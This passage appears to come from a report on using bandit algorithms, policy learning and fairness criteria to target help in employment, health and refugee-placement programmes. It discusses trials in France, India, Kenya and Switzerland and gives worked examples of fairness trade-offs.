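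Here $\Pi$ is the class of rules, $q$ is the baseline and $V$ is the average result. To avoid the winner's curse, the method learns a rule from the people who arrived earlier and tests it on the next person. It then adds that person to the data, learns a new rule and moves on to the following one. If $A$ is the help the person got, $p(A)$ the probability of getting it and $Y$ the result, the person contributes

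$$\frac{\left(\mathbf 1\{A = \pi(X)\} - q(A)\right)\,Y}{p(A)}$$

Suppose the rule picks cash for someone, and both the baseline and the trial give each of the four options to a quarter of people. A person who got cash and found work contributes (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3. A person who got another option and found work contributes −0.25/0.25 = −1. Anyone who didn't find work contributes 0. The average is positive only if people are more likely to find work when they get what the rule picks. The full method also gives less weight to noisier contributions.

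The new estimates were generally more conservative than the original ones, but they still support targeting for Syrians. This is a weaker result than showing that targeting works for everyone in the trial. The method also assumes that people who arrived late in the trial were similar to those who arrived early.

An agency can use such an estimate to decide whether to build a targeting system. If even the top of the plausible range is worth less than the system would cost, the agency should spend the money elsewhere.

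### Emails to French jobseekers

The French employment service, then called Pôle emploi, lets jobseekers create an online skills profile and publish it for recruiters to search. Only about 20% publish one. In early 2023, Hoffmann, Picard and colleagues tried to encourage more people to use the profiles (*An Adaptive Experiment to Boost Online Skill Signaling and Visibility*, 2023). They wrote 16 emails and sent each at either 9am or 3pm, which gave their algorithm 32 options. Some emails only introduced the profile. Others mentioned how many recruiters used the site, gave step-by-step instructions, or offered a workshop or a meeting with a caseworker.

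Each week for seven weeks, the researchers drew 36,000 jobseekers at random. They sent nothing to 24,000 of them and one email each to the other 12,000. They chose the emails at random in the first week and by Thompson sampling after that, using the results so far and facts about each jobseeker, such as age, job experience and the lowest wage the person would accept. The reward was 1 if the person visited the profile pages within a week and 0 otherwise.

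The emails themselves worked:

| Within seven days | No email | Extra with an email |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the profile pages | 2.8% | 2.5 points |
| Changed the profile | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Published the profile or renewed it | 0.8% | 0.5 points |

Using Thompson sampling to choose emails did not detectably increase their effect. The effect was 0.03 points smaller in the six weeks when the algorithm was used than in the first week, a difference that chance easily explains. The researchers then used all the data to build a fixed rule, a small decision tree that assigned one of four emails based on how many jobs a person was looking for, how long their benefits would last and the lowest wage they would accept. They tested the rule on new people against randomly chosen emails, with an average of 38,000 people per group. Visits were 0.2 points higher under the rule, a difference that could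 also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The most likely reason is that the emails were too similar. More than half of the people in the final test who followed the rule got the shortest email. Its success suggests that people mainly needed a reminder that the profile existed. Two additions, the workshop and a passage on how profiles improve the agency's service, each seem to have reduced visits by about half a point.

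Differences this small are also hard to learn. In the first week, each of the 32 options went to about 375 people, so the standard error of each option's visit rate was about 1.2 percentage points. If the options had kept equal shares for all seven weeks, it would still have been about 0.4 points. Hoffmann and colleagues also suspect that their flexible prediction model, which considered many personal characteristics, learned too slowly. They set the minimum chance of each option at 0.5%, so a matching case could have a weight of up to 200 in a later evaluation, ten times the maximum in Jordan.

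### Whether a published profile is a good proxy for a job

The French trial rewarded visits, but for a visit to lead to a job, the person has to publish a profile, and then a recruiter has to find it, contact them and hire them. There was only about one extra published profile for every five extra visitors.

A published profile might help jobseekers. Hoffmann and colleagues cite experiments in which credible information about people's skills improved their labour market results, but they also point out that easy access to information on job platforms doesn't always help. A third of French jobseekers saw no benefit from the profile in identifying their skills, finding suitable vacancies or talking to their caseworker. The 2023 draft gives no employment results, so the trial can't show whether publishing a profile is a good proxy for finding work.

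Following the same people's employment would probably not show whether publishing a profile helps them find work. Suppose publishing raised a person's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, which would be a large effect. The emails led an extra 0.5% of people to publish, so they would raise overall employment by only 0.05 points. If a fifth of people normally found work during the follow-up, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 0.17 points, even with 252,000 people. The agency would need to test a stronger intervention, such as having caseworkers complete the profile with randomly chosen clients, and then compare those clients' employment with that of the other clients.

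Visits are also a doubtful reward because of who responded most to the emails. The email raised visits by 5.4 points among the fifth of jobseekers with the largest response, and by 0.9 points among the fifth with the smallest. In the first group, 67% had used the agency's website in the previous month, compared with 11% in the second. The first group also had more experience and included more executives. If messages were expensive and the agency could afford only a few, a policy that maximised extra visits would favour people who were already close to work, even if it measured the effect on visits correctly, because it would not be measuring the effect on jobs.

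Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, measured re-employment instead. They used jobseekers' beliefs and search behaviour to identify pessimists who searched little and aimed low. Most online help tells people to consider new occupations, but the researchers encouraged this group to search harder and apply for better-paid jobs in the occupations they already had in mind. In a randomised trial, this increased their search effort, raised the lowest wage they would accept and improved their re-employment outcomes. The method did not use a bandit algorithm, but its success suggests that matching the help to a diagnosed problem can matter more than having an algorithm choose among many similar messages.

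### How SAHELI decides whom to phone

SAHELI was built for a health programme, not an employment service, but it is relevant because health workers used its restless bandit for several years. ARMMAN, the Indian charity from the reward-writing tests, runs the programme, and about 22% of the women who get its automated messages drop out within three months. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that ARMMAN began using SAHELI to choose whom to phone in April 2022, and that the system served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025.

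A mother's state in a given week is "engaging" if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The reward is 1 for each week she is engaging.

To rank the mothers, the system calculates a **Whittle index** for each one. Imagine that the charity received a payment, $\lambda$, for every week in which it didn't phone a mother. If the payment were zero, phoning her would be worthwhile whenever it did any good. As the payment rises, not phoning becomes more attractive. The index is the payment at which the two choices are equally good:

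$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

Here $Q_\lambda(s,\cdot)$ is the total discounted reward, including payments, if the charity makes that choice now and the best choices afterwards. Health workers phone as many mothers as they have time for, starting with those with the highest indices. The payment works much like the capacity charge in the reward.

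The calculation is short in a simple case. Suppose a mother isn't listening, and a call has no effect on mothers who already are. Let $n$ be her chance of listening next week without a call, $c$ the chance with a call, and $k$ the chance that she keeps listening for another week once she has started. Then

$$W = \frac{\gamma\,(c-n)}{1-\gamma\,(k-n)}$$

With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, three imaginary mothers would have these indices:

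| | Asha | Bina | Charu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens next week without a call | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Listens next week with a call | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Keeps listening for another week | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Whittle index | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

A call would raise Asha's and Bina's chances of listening next week by the same amount. Asha comes first because she is likely to keep listening. Charu is the most likely to listen after a call, but she will probably start listening again without one.

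Nobody knows these chances, so a neural network predicts them from registration details such as age, education and phone ownership. The project trained the network in two ways. Two-stage learning trains it to predict as accurately as possible, then calculates the indices from its predictions. Decision-focused learning trains it so that the resulting calls score as well as possible in an off-policy evaluation on past records. A prediction error matters less if it doesn't change whom the health workers phone, and only decision-focused learning takes this into account.

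### What the calls achieved

The first trial followed 23,003 mothers for seven weeks. One group received calls chosen by the index, another received calls in a fixed rotation, and the third received no calls. Listening usually declines over time. Compared with no calls, index-chosen calls prevented 32% of the decline (p = 0.044), while rotation calls prevented 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The evidence that the index did better than the rotation was weaker (p = 0.098).

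A second trial compared the two ways of training the network. It had three groups of 3,000 mothers, and health workers phoned 300 mothers a week in two of them for six weeks:

| | Lost weeks of listening prevented | Share of the decline prevented | Extra weeks per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage learning | 181 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Decision-focused learning | 560 | 31% | 0.31 |

Health workers made the same number of calls in both groups, so choosing mothers better tripled the benefit per call. However, two-stage learning prevented only 10% of the decline in this trial, compared with 32% in the first, so an agency can't count on a gain from one trial recurring in the next.

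These trials measured only listening. To find out whether the calls also affected health, the project ran a larger study with 34,453 mothers. It randomly assigned them to an intervention or control group and used decision-focused learning to select mothers in both. Health workers phoned the selected mothers in the intervention group but not those in the control group. Interviewers who didn't know the group assignments surveyed the selected mothers three months after the expected delivery date.

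| Answer | Control | Intervention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Gave a birth weight of 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

*Decisions and Deployment* describes all three differences as significant, but the iron result misses the usual 5% threshold. The birth-weight question was meant to test whether mothers had kept track of an important fact about their baby, so it does not measure their health behavior. The survey covered various health topics, and some differences are likely to appear by chance when researchers ask many questions. Interviewers also completed only 1,554 of the 3,024 interviews they attempted, and the answers were self-reported.

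Even so, better use of calcium is closer to the programme's goal than 30 seconds of listening. The study doesn't show that listening caused the improvement, though. A health worker can give advice or reassurance during a call, so the calls might have improved health behaviour without changing listening. The study also compared calls with no calls rather than comparing different ways of choosing mothers, so the evidence that the index chooses well still comes from the listening trials.

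The equivalent for a job centre would be to show first that a policy gets more clients to attend meetings, and then that phoning the clients it selects helps them find work. A further trial would have to test whether phoning those clients leads to more work than phoning the clients counsellors would have chosen.

### Why looking ahead can matter

A simulation of Keheala, a health service in Kenya, gives some idea of what a system gains by considering later weeks. Keheala helps people with tuberculosis keep taking their medicine, and patients confirm by phone each day that they have taken it. Staff call those who have stopped confirming, but on an average day about eight times as many patients are eligible for a call as staff can reach.

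Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, used data from Keheala's pilot to simulate several ways of choosing whom to phone. A contextual bandit designed to raise the next day's confirmations performed as well as the service's existing rule with 23 calls a day instead of 26. When staff could make very few calls, the bandit did worse than the rule because it gathered too little data to learn from.

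Baek and colleagues' own method looks further ahead but needs no new experiments. It uses the pilot's records to predict each patient's future confirmations with and without a call today, assuming that the existing rule applies afterwards. Staff then phone the patients for whom the difference is largest. In the simulation, this performed as well as the existing rule with less than half as many calls. Unlike SAHELI, the method doesn't assume that a patient has only two states. Baek and colleagues note that nobody knows how well the Whittle index works if such a model is wrong.

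A job centre with records of past meetings and calls could use the same method without letting an algorithm experiment on clients. It would still need to test the method in a trial, because the Kenyan result depends on the simulation being realistic.

### Placing refugees in Switzerland

The Swiss trial came closest to measuring the outcome an employment service wants. Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons, or regions, and most stay where officials first place them. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoMatch, a system that recommends a canton for each family or single person.

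GeoMatch predicts what share of the next three years each adult would spend in work in each canton. It uses only a few facts, such as age, sex, nationality and native language, because the Swiss register doesn't record education or earlier jobs. It then looks for the placements with the highest total predicted employment, subject to quotas for each canton and nationality group. Because cases arrive one at a time, it also simulates future arrivals, so as to save scarce places for the people likely to need them. The simulation resembles the arrival models for training places, but GeoMatch makes one decision per case and never makes a placement just to learn from the result.

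Between January 2020 and June 2023, a lottery assigned each case either GeoMatch's recommendation or a random canton that fitted the quotas. The random choice approximated normal practice. Placement officers could override the recommendation, but neither they nor the refugees knew whether it came from GeoMatch. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so GeoMatch couldn't do better simply by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

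The analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records:

| | Random canton | Gain with GeoMatch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 points | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| An adult in work at month 36 | 47.7% | 5.2 points | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| An adult held one job for at least six months | 40.2% | 5.6 points | 1.5 to 9.6 |
| An adult worked at any time in the three years | 60.9% | 2.3 points | −1.6 to 6.1 |

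Employment in the two groups was almost the same throughout the first year, and the gap then widened until the end of the follow-up. Evaluators who looked only at employment after six or twelve months would have concluded that GeoMatch didn't work. They might have concluded the same if they had counted anyone who had ever had a job, because the clearest gains were in lasting jobs.

The researchers chose the share of months in work as their main measure before they received any employment data, but added the month-36 and six-month-job measures later. The interval for the main result only just excludes zero. When they calculated the result per adult instead of per case, the gain was 1.95 points and the interval included zero.

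That smaller estimate, a gain of 0.7 months of work per adult, is worth about 1,365 francs in lower benefits and higher contributions. Running GeoMatch costs 50 francs per adult, excluding development costs. By this calculation, the government gains 27 francs for every franc it spends on running the system, so even a much smaller effect could cover the running costs.

The trial also allows a rare comparison between a forecast from old records and a field result. An earlier study of Swiss records had predicted that this kind of matching would raise employment in the third year by 11 points. In the trial, the gain per adult at month 36 was 4.6 points. Bansak and colleagues attribute much of the difference to conditions the earlier study didn't include. The trial had strict nationality quotas, placed people as they arrived instead of all at once, and gave the system less information.

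The researchers expect a less restricted system to do better, partly because GeoMatch could use only about half the available places during the trial. This is plausible but untested. The trial included only people whom officials could place in any canton, and 84% of the adults were men. Refugees could also have competed for jobs despite the separate quotas. If well-matched refugees took jobs that others in the same canton would have got, the gain for the country would be smaller than the gain in the trial.

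### When the labour market changes after training

The Swiss trial began weeks before the pandemic closed shops, restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs. GeoMatch had been trained on data from people who arrived in a very different labour market. Researchers call this mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use it **distribution shift**.

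For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the gain in months worked over three years was indistinguishable from zero. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, it was 3.9 points, or about 17%. The difference between the two periods was 4.6 points (p = 0.039, or 0.070 without adjusting for people's characteristics). The researchers had warned in advance that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but they had not planned this comparison.

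They also checked whether people did best in the cantons that GeoMatch ranked highest for them. Among people placed during the pandemic, rank and outcomes were almost unrelated in the upper half of the rankings, from which GeoMatch chose most of their cantons. Later arrivals did better the higher their canton ranked. GeoMatch predicted a gain in both periods, so officials could not have detected the problem from its predictions alone.

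At month 36, however, the gain was 5.5 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023 and 5.2 points for everyone, which implies nearly 5 points for those placed during the pandemic. The pandemic may therefore have delayed the benefit of a good placement more than it removed it, though this is rough arithmetic on imprecise estimates. The trial can't separate the effect of the labour market's recovery from the effects of other differences between the periods, such as the newer data in the later models.

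The researchers retrained GeoMatch about every three months, but this couldn't solve the problem quickly because, in early 2021, complete three-year results existed only for people who had arrived by early 2018. Bansak and colleagues suggest using short-term proxies to update such models sooner. That could help, but first-year employment hardly differed between the two groups in this trial, so it might be a poor guide to which placements are better.

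Short-term changes in behaviour can also bias bandits that learn within a few weeks. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that their algorithm assumed stable behaviour, but jobseekers may visit the agency's website less during holidays. If an option happens to go to more people in a quiet week, it can look worse than it is. Each week one group got no email, which protected the researchers' estimates of the emails' overall effect from this bias, but the algorithm learned only from people who got one.

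A job centre could repeat the Swiss check on rankings every few months using a small random comparison group. If the clients a policy ranks highest for a course no longer gain more from it than other clients, the centre should return to its previous practice for those decisions until it has retrained and retested the policy.

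## Judging fairness over time

A job centre can measure impact correctly, avoid cream-skimming and still pass over the people who are worst off. They don't always gain the most from a course, and when they gain less, a policy that maximises total impact gives the places to people who gain more.

According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, the Austrian employment service expected its profiling system to make programmes more effective by directing them to the people who would benefit most. The system gave everyone who registered a score for their chance of finding work. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) describes the plan to use these scores to concentrate help on people with middling prospects and offer little to those with good or bad ones. The Flemish service instead prioritised need, using its risk score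 to contact the people at highest risk first.

Both services relied on a forecast of who would stay unemployed, which doesn't show whom a course would help. The Austrian score also counted caring duties against women but not against men. Under the plan, this made women with these duties more likely to be placed in the group that got little help.

### Four tests that can disagree

People who call an allocation fair may mean any of several things:

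| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equal chance of help | The same share of each group gets help |
| Equal gain from help | The average impact is the same in each group, counting members who got no help |
| Smaller gap at the end | The groups' outcome levels are closer together than under current practice |
| Priority to the worst off | A gain counts for more if the person would otherwise do badly |

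*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* uses the term "action fairness" for equal chances of being assigned to each programme and "value fairness" for fairness judged by results. Equal chances make little sense for some programmes, such as a course in the local language. Sending equal shares of native speakers and foreigners to the course would waste the native speakers' time and might keep them out of work for longer.

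Suppose a job centre has 100 course places and two groups of 100 clients each. Without the course, 60% of group X and 30% of group Y would find work. The course raises a client's chance by 8 percentage points in group X and 6 percentage points in group Y. Within each group, a lottery decides who gets a place.

| Places for X and Y | In work, X | In work, Y | Total in work | Gap | Summed logarithms |
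|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 68 | 30 | 98 | 38 | 0.125 |
| 50 and 50 | 64 | 33 | 97 | 31 | 0.160 |
| 43 and 57 | 63.4 | 33.4 | 96.9 | 30 | 0.164 |
| 0 and 100 | 60 | 36 | 96 | 24 | 0.182 |

The last column adds up the logarithm of each group's proportional rise in employment. For the last row, that is $\ln(36/30) = 0.182$.

To maximise total employment, the centre would give every place to X. Giving both groups an equal chance of help means 50 places each, which widens the gap from 30 points to 31 because X gains more per place. For both groups to gain equally, Y needs 57 places, and the gap stays at 30 points. To minimise the gap, or to put the worst-off group first, the centre has to give every place to Y, and two fewer people find work than if X had got them all.

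Reducing the gap and giving priority to the worst off favour the same choice here, but they can conflict. If one programme would bring the groups to 70% and 36%, and another to 58% and 34%, the second leaves a much smaller gap although both groups do worse under it. An agency should therefore never judge a policy by the gap alone.

### Putting weights into the reward

Priority to the worst off enters the reward as a weight on each person's expected impact:

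$$r(x,a) = w(x)\,\tau(x,a) - \lambda\,c(a)$$

Here $\tau(x,a)$ is the expected impact and $w(x)$ is the weight. The cost term is the same as before. If every weight is 1, the policy maximises total employment. In the example, Y gets the places once a job in Y counts for more than $8/6$ (about 1.33) times as much as a job in X.

Summed logarithms produce weights of this kind automatically. For small gains, the weight is one divided by the group's present employment rate, so a job in Y counts twice as much as one in X. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, work with a wider family of rules that has a single setting, $p$:

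$$W_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$N$ is the number of groups and $v_i$ is the result for group $i$. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it ranks policies by the sum of the logarithms of the groups' results, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off group counts. If the centre has to give all 100 places to one group, the formula favours X when $p$ is above about 0.57 and Y when it is below.

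Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal argument for summing the logarithms of the groups' results. They set out four conditions for a fairness measure: a policy that helps someone and hurts nobody must score higher, swapping the groups' names must change nothing, only proportional changes may affect the ranking, and a mixture of a better and a worse policy must be able to match any policy in between. They prove that only measures that rank policies by the product of the groups' results meet all four. Summing the logarithms gives the same ranking.

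The result depends mostly on the condition about proportional changes, which an agency could reasonably reject. Employment rises by 20% in Y and 13% in X, which favours Y. But the share of people without work falls from 40% to 32% in X, a drop of 20%, and from 70% to 64% in Y, a drop of under 9%. An agency that measures proportional cuts in joblessness would therefore choose X.

Logarithms can also give extreme weight to groups with very low employment. Raising a group's employment from 1% to 2% scores 0.69, nearly four times as much as raising group Y's from 30% to 36%. An agency that uses logarithms would need to cap the weights.

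Fixed weights have a practical advantage: the total reward is still a sum over clients, so the usual learning methods apply. With a product or a minimum, the value of helping one client depends on how everyone else is doing. Mandal and Gan show that a computer can still find the best policy if it knows how every action changes the state. If it has to learn this by trial and error and the objective is the product, the worst-case loss from learning grows exponentially with the number of groups.

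The ministry or parliament that sets the programme's aims should set the weights and publish them. A programmer who leaves every weight at 1 is also making a choice, usually without anyone's approval. Officials may find it hard to choose a value of $p$, especially since a small change can produce a very different policy, as Kim and colleagues point out. Their method computes a short list of policies such that, for any $p$, at least one comes close to the best achievable score. For a health programme that can contact only some of its members, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best score. Staff could then compare what each policy did for people of different ages and levels of education.

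### Swiss evidence on programmes, sex and nationality

In Switzerland, men and women seem to gain about equally from the same programme. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) estimates the change in months of employment compared with no programme:

| | Men, first year | Women, first year | Men, third year | Women, third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | −0.64 | −0.65 | +0.71 | +0.77 |
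| Training course | −1.53 | −1.59 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

Equal gains don't close an existing gap. Zezulka and Genin used records of people registered as unemployed in 2003. Among them, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, as did 51.5% of foreigners and 35.7% of Swiss citizens.

Zezulka and Genin tested whether a "fair" risk score would narrow the gap between women and men. They estimated how each of six programmes would affect each person. Vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. They then trained one risk score without a fairness constraint and two with different constraints. One constraint pushed the scores towards being independent of sex, and the other pushed the model towards identifying equal shares of the men and women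 who would become long-term unemployed.

For each score, they simulated the Flemish and Austrian ways of setting priorities on 32,148 people. They assigned people to the available places either by choosing the best remaining programme for each person or at random, since real caseworkers' choices would probably fall somewhere between the two.

Both constraints left a larger gap in long-term unemployment between women and men than the ordinary score did, under every priority rule and assignment method. Women's ordinary risk scores were higher on average, so more women got places on the courses that worked. The constraints lowered women's scores, and the places then went to men and women in roughly equal numbers. Long-term unemployment fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the gap hardly changed. The Austrian rule was also no more efficient than the Flemish one, which undermines the main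 argument for it.

This result depends on what the agency does with the score. If the agency withheld help from people at high risk, the same ordinary score would work against women. The result also depends on whether the records contain all of the caseworkers' reasons and whether each programme works as well when its places go to different people.

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* used the same public data to pursue equal chances instead of a smaller gap. Its method replaces each client's age, earnings and qualifications with a rank among people of the same sex and nationality group. A Swiss man at the 60th percentile of earnings for Swiss men therefore counts the same as a foreign woman at the 60th percentile for foreign women. The method fits a shallow policy tree to the ranks, then converts the ranks back into ordinary numbers so that staff can read the rule.

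The table shows the estimated months in work over a 31-month period. The last column shows how strongly the assigned programme depends on sex and nationality, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Rule | Months in work | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' assignments | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
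| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree fitted to adjusted data | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |

Leaving out sex and nationality removed less than half of the association, because age, earnings and qualifications differ between the groups. When the researchers counted only employment in later months, the association was stronger without sex and nationality than with them. An agency therefore can't make a policy fair just by removing variables such as these from its data.

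The adjustment doesn't seem to reduce the overall benefit, but the trees' targeting had achieved little to begin with. The unadjusted tree that left out sex and nationality improved on giving everyone the same computer course by only 0.01 months. In an agency where targeting achieves more, equalising chances could reduce the benefit more. Compared with that unadjusted tree, the adjusted one lowered the expected result for 4.9% of people and raised it for 5.0%, by about two months in the most affected groups. Those who lost and those who gained both tended to be older people with low past earnings, so the adjustment mostly redistributed help among people who were already struggling.

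Some clients may find it unfair that the adjusted rule sets different earnings and qualification thresholds for men and women and for Swiss and foreign clients. Two people with the same record can therefore get different courses. Whether an agency may do this is a legal question.

Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, take the fourth approach, priority to the worst off. They warn that assigning people by predicted outcomes can increase inequality if most of the improvement goes to people who were already doing well. They propose transforming the predicted outcomes before matching so that gains for the worst off count for more. With a square root, for example, raising one person's work from 4 months to 9 counts as much as raising another's from 16 to 25, because each root rises by one.

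### Why a check at one date can mislead

A policy can pass the same fairness test every year while the gap in employment between groups grows. Suppose a course requires a certificate held by 50 of the 100 people in group X and 20 of the 100 in group Y. Each year, the agency gives places to 40% of the certificate holders in each group, choosing people who haven't taken the course before. Equally qualified people have equal chances, so the policy passes the test. After two years, 40 people in X and 16 in Y have taken the course. If it raises each participant's chance of work by 10 percentage points, the gap between the groups' average chances of work has grown by 2.4 points. Having taken the course may also help participants qualify for the next one.

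Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of bank lending. They trained one lender to approve equal shares of creditworthy applicants in two groups. It met this target early. The constraint then stopped affecting its decisions, and it behaved like a lender that maximized only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. Another lender, trained to reduce the wealth gap between the groups, closed it, lent to nearly everyone and earned two thirds of the maximum profit.

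Missing outcomes can hide a gap as well. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a job centre that follows up only its trainees doesn't learn what happens to everyone else. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that finding no disparity among the people accepted doesn't guarantee that there is none overall. For example, a test might compare the chance of acceptance for qualified people in each group. If the data contain only people who were accepted, that rate is 100% in both groups whatever the policy does, so the test can't detect a gap.

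Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only if the predictions are good for both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the shares of the two groups that got no help, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ are the average amounts by which the model overestimates those people's results. Suppose X is 30 points ahead of Y. Half of X and 90% of Y got no help, and the model overestimates their employment by 4 points in X and 20 points in Y. The observed gap is $30 + 0.5 \times 4 - 0.9 \times 20 = 14$ points, less than half the true one. A policy trained to reduce the observed gap could succeed by refusing more people whose results the model overestimates.

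A job centre can avoid much of this by using payroll records to follow everyone who registers. To also compare how much each group gains, it needs to offer some places in each group by lottery.

People also respond to the way an agency treats them. Suppose 100 people in group Y ask for a course and 20 get it. This discourages people, so only 40 ask the next year, and 12 get it. The success rate rises from 20% to 30%, but fewer people get help. In the simulation by Palit and colleagues, women gradually stopped applying to the lender that aimed for equal approval rates. An assessor should therefore count people who could have applied as well as those who did.

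A risk score can fail a fairness check because the agency's help worked. Zezulka and Genin describe a proof that if a score is equally reliable for two groups before an agency uses it, it will generally stop being so afterwards. For example, if the agency gives effective courses to women with high scores, fewer of them will stay unemployed than the score predicted, and the score will look biased against women.

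### What the long-run simulations assume

*Simulating Eutopia* assumes that borrowers who repay become richer and those who default are no poorer than before, which favours lending to nearly everyone. A job centre can't assume this about training, since lock-in can keep a client out of work for months. The paper also keeps each applicant's chance of default fixed, so a loan can make people richer but not more likely to repay. These simplifications make the comparison between the two lenders clear, but an employment service can't use the two-thirds figure to estimate what it would have to give up for a smaller gap.

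Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, propose a test that is closer to an employment service's concerns. They add up each person's changes in qualifications over the whole period and require the average total to be equal across groups. They then divide any difference between groups into three parts by comparing the policy with one that never helps anyone. For a job centre, the first part would be what a course teaches directly. The second would be the course's later effects, such as a certificate that leads to better training. The third would come from people's surroundings, as when one group lives where employers train their own staff. Without this division, an agency might blame or credit its policy for a difference the policy didn't cause.

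Equal gains leave the starting gap in place over many years, just as they do in the course example. An agency that wants to close the gap needs a different target.

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (2022) addresses employment services directly. As Zezulka and Genin describe it, it models how using profiling to allocate programmes affects unemployed people's skills in the long run. Two assumptions can change the answer to such a question a great deal: how long the gains last, and whether the people who get help take jobs from others. Suppose the job centre gives all its places to group Y for five years, and each year's courses add 6 points to Y's employment:

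| Assumption | In work, X | In work, Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains last in full | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Half of the accumulated gain fades each year | 60% | 41.6% | 18.4 |
| Half fades, and every three extra jobs in Y cost X one | 56.1% | 41.6% | 14.5 |

The policy closes the gap completely under the first assumption and by less than half under the second. Under the third, the gap is smaller than under the second, but only because people in X have lost jobs. Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement. Anyone using such a model should ask for results under several assumptions and for each group's employment separately.

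### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor, such as an auditor or a research team outside the agency, could work through these steps:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results. Sex and nationality together give four groups, as in the Swiss tree study. Combined groups matter because a policy might treat women and foreigners well on average but not foreign women. Four groups give six pairs, so two measures mean 12 comparisons. If these were independent and no real differences existed, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level.
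2. Report the share of each group that gets each intervention, the impact, and the outcome level. Include everyone who was eligible, not just those who applied or stayed on the register.
3. Measure all three at several dates, such as 6, 12 and 36 months. An early check would make training look unfair to whichever group got more of it, because of lock-in.
4. Check that there are enough people to detect a difference that would matter.
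5. Compare the policy with current practice and at least one alternative, and report the results for each group side by side.

The tests need very different numbers of people. These figures are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level:

| Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| One group has a 25% chance of help and the other has 20% | About 1,100 in each group |
| Help raises Y's employment from 30% to 36% | About 960 with help and 960 without |
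| Help adds 8 points in X but only 6 in Y | About 17,600 with help and 17,600 without, in each group |

A large job centre could check for equal chances within a year. Checking for equal gains takes around 70,000 people in this example, so only a national service or several services together could do it. If there are too few people, the assessor should report the range of plausible differences rather than say that the policy passed.

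When the tests conflict, the assessor can start by removing options that are hard to defend. If a programme reduces employment in a group, the agency should stop offering it to that group unless another important benefit justifies the loss. The agency should also drop any policy if an available alternative does better for at least one group and at least as well for the others.

Officials still have to choose weights, and a single number can make that choice easier to discuss. In the course example, they have to decide whether a job for someone in Y is worth at least a third more than a job for someone in X. If the gain in Y could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 points, the required weight on Y's jobs ranges from 2.7 down to 0.9. Officials who would give Y's jobs double weight couldn't yet be sure which group to choose, and a larger trial might help them more than further debate about fairness.

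### Fair shares of a programme that is too small

Critics object that these judgements of fairness take the programme as given. An agency could fairly divide 100 places on poor courses when it should have bought 1,000 places on good ones. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, report the broader criticism that fairness research leaves its assumptions unexamined and expects too much of fairness as a remedy for long-standing structural problems. They also show how giving a model too few actions to choose from can do harm. If a power company's model allows only a high or a low price, customers may pay the high one when a normal price would have been best.

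The Swiss figures support the critics' point about size. Only about 2.7% of the unemployed people in the tree study took a vocational or computer course. If all those places had gone to women and cut their risk by 11 percentage points, the gap in long-term unemployment would have narrowed by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 3.9 to 3.2. The tree study also estimated that sending everyone on a computer course would add 3.3 months of work compared with the caseworkers' assignments, which left three quarters of people without a programme. The difference between the trees with the strongest and weakest links to sex and nationality was 0.03 months.

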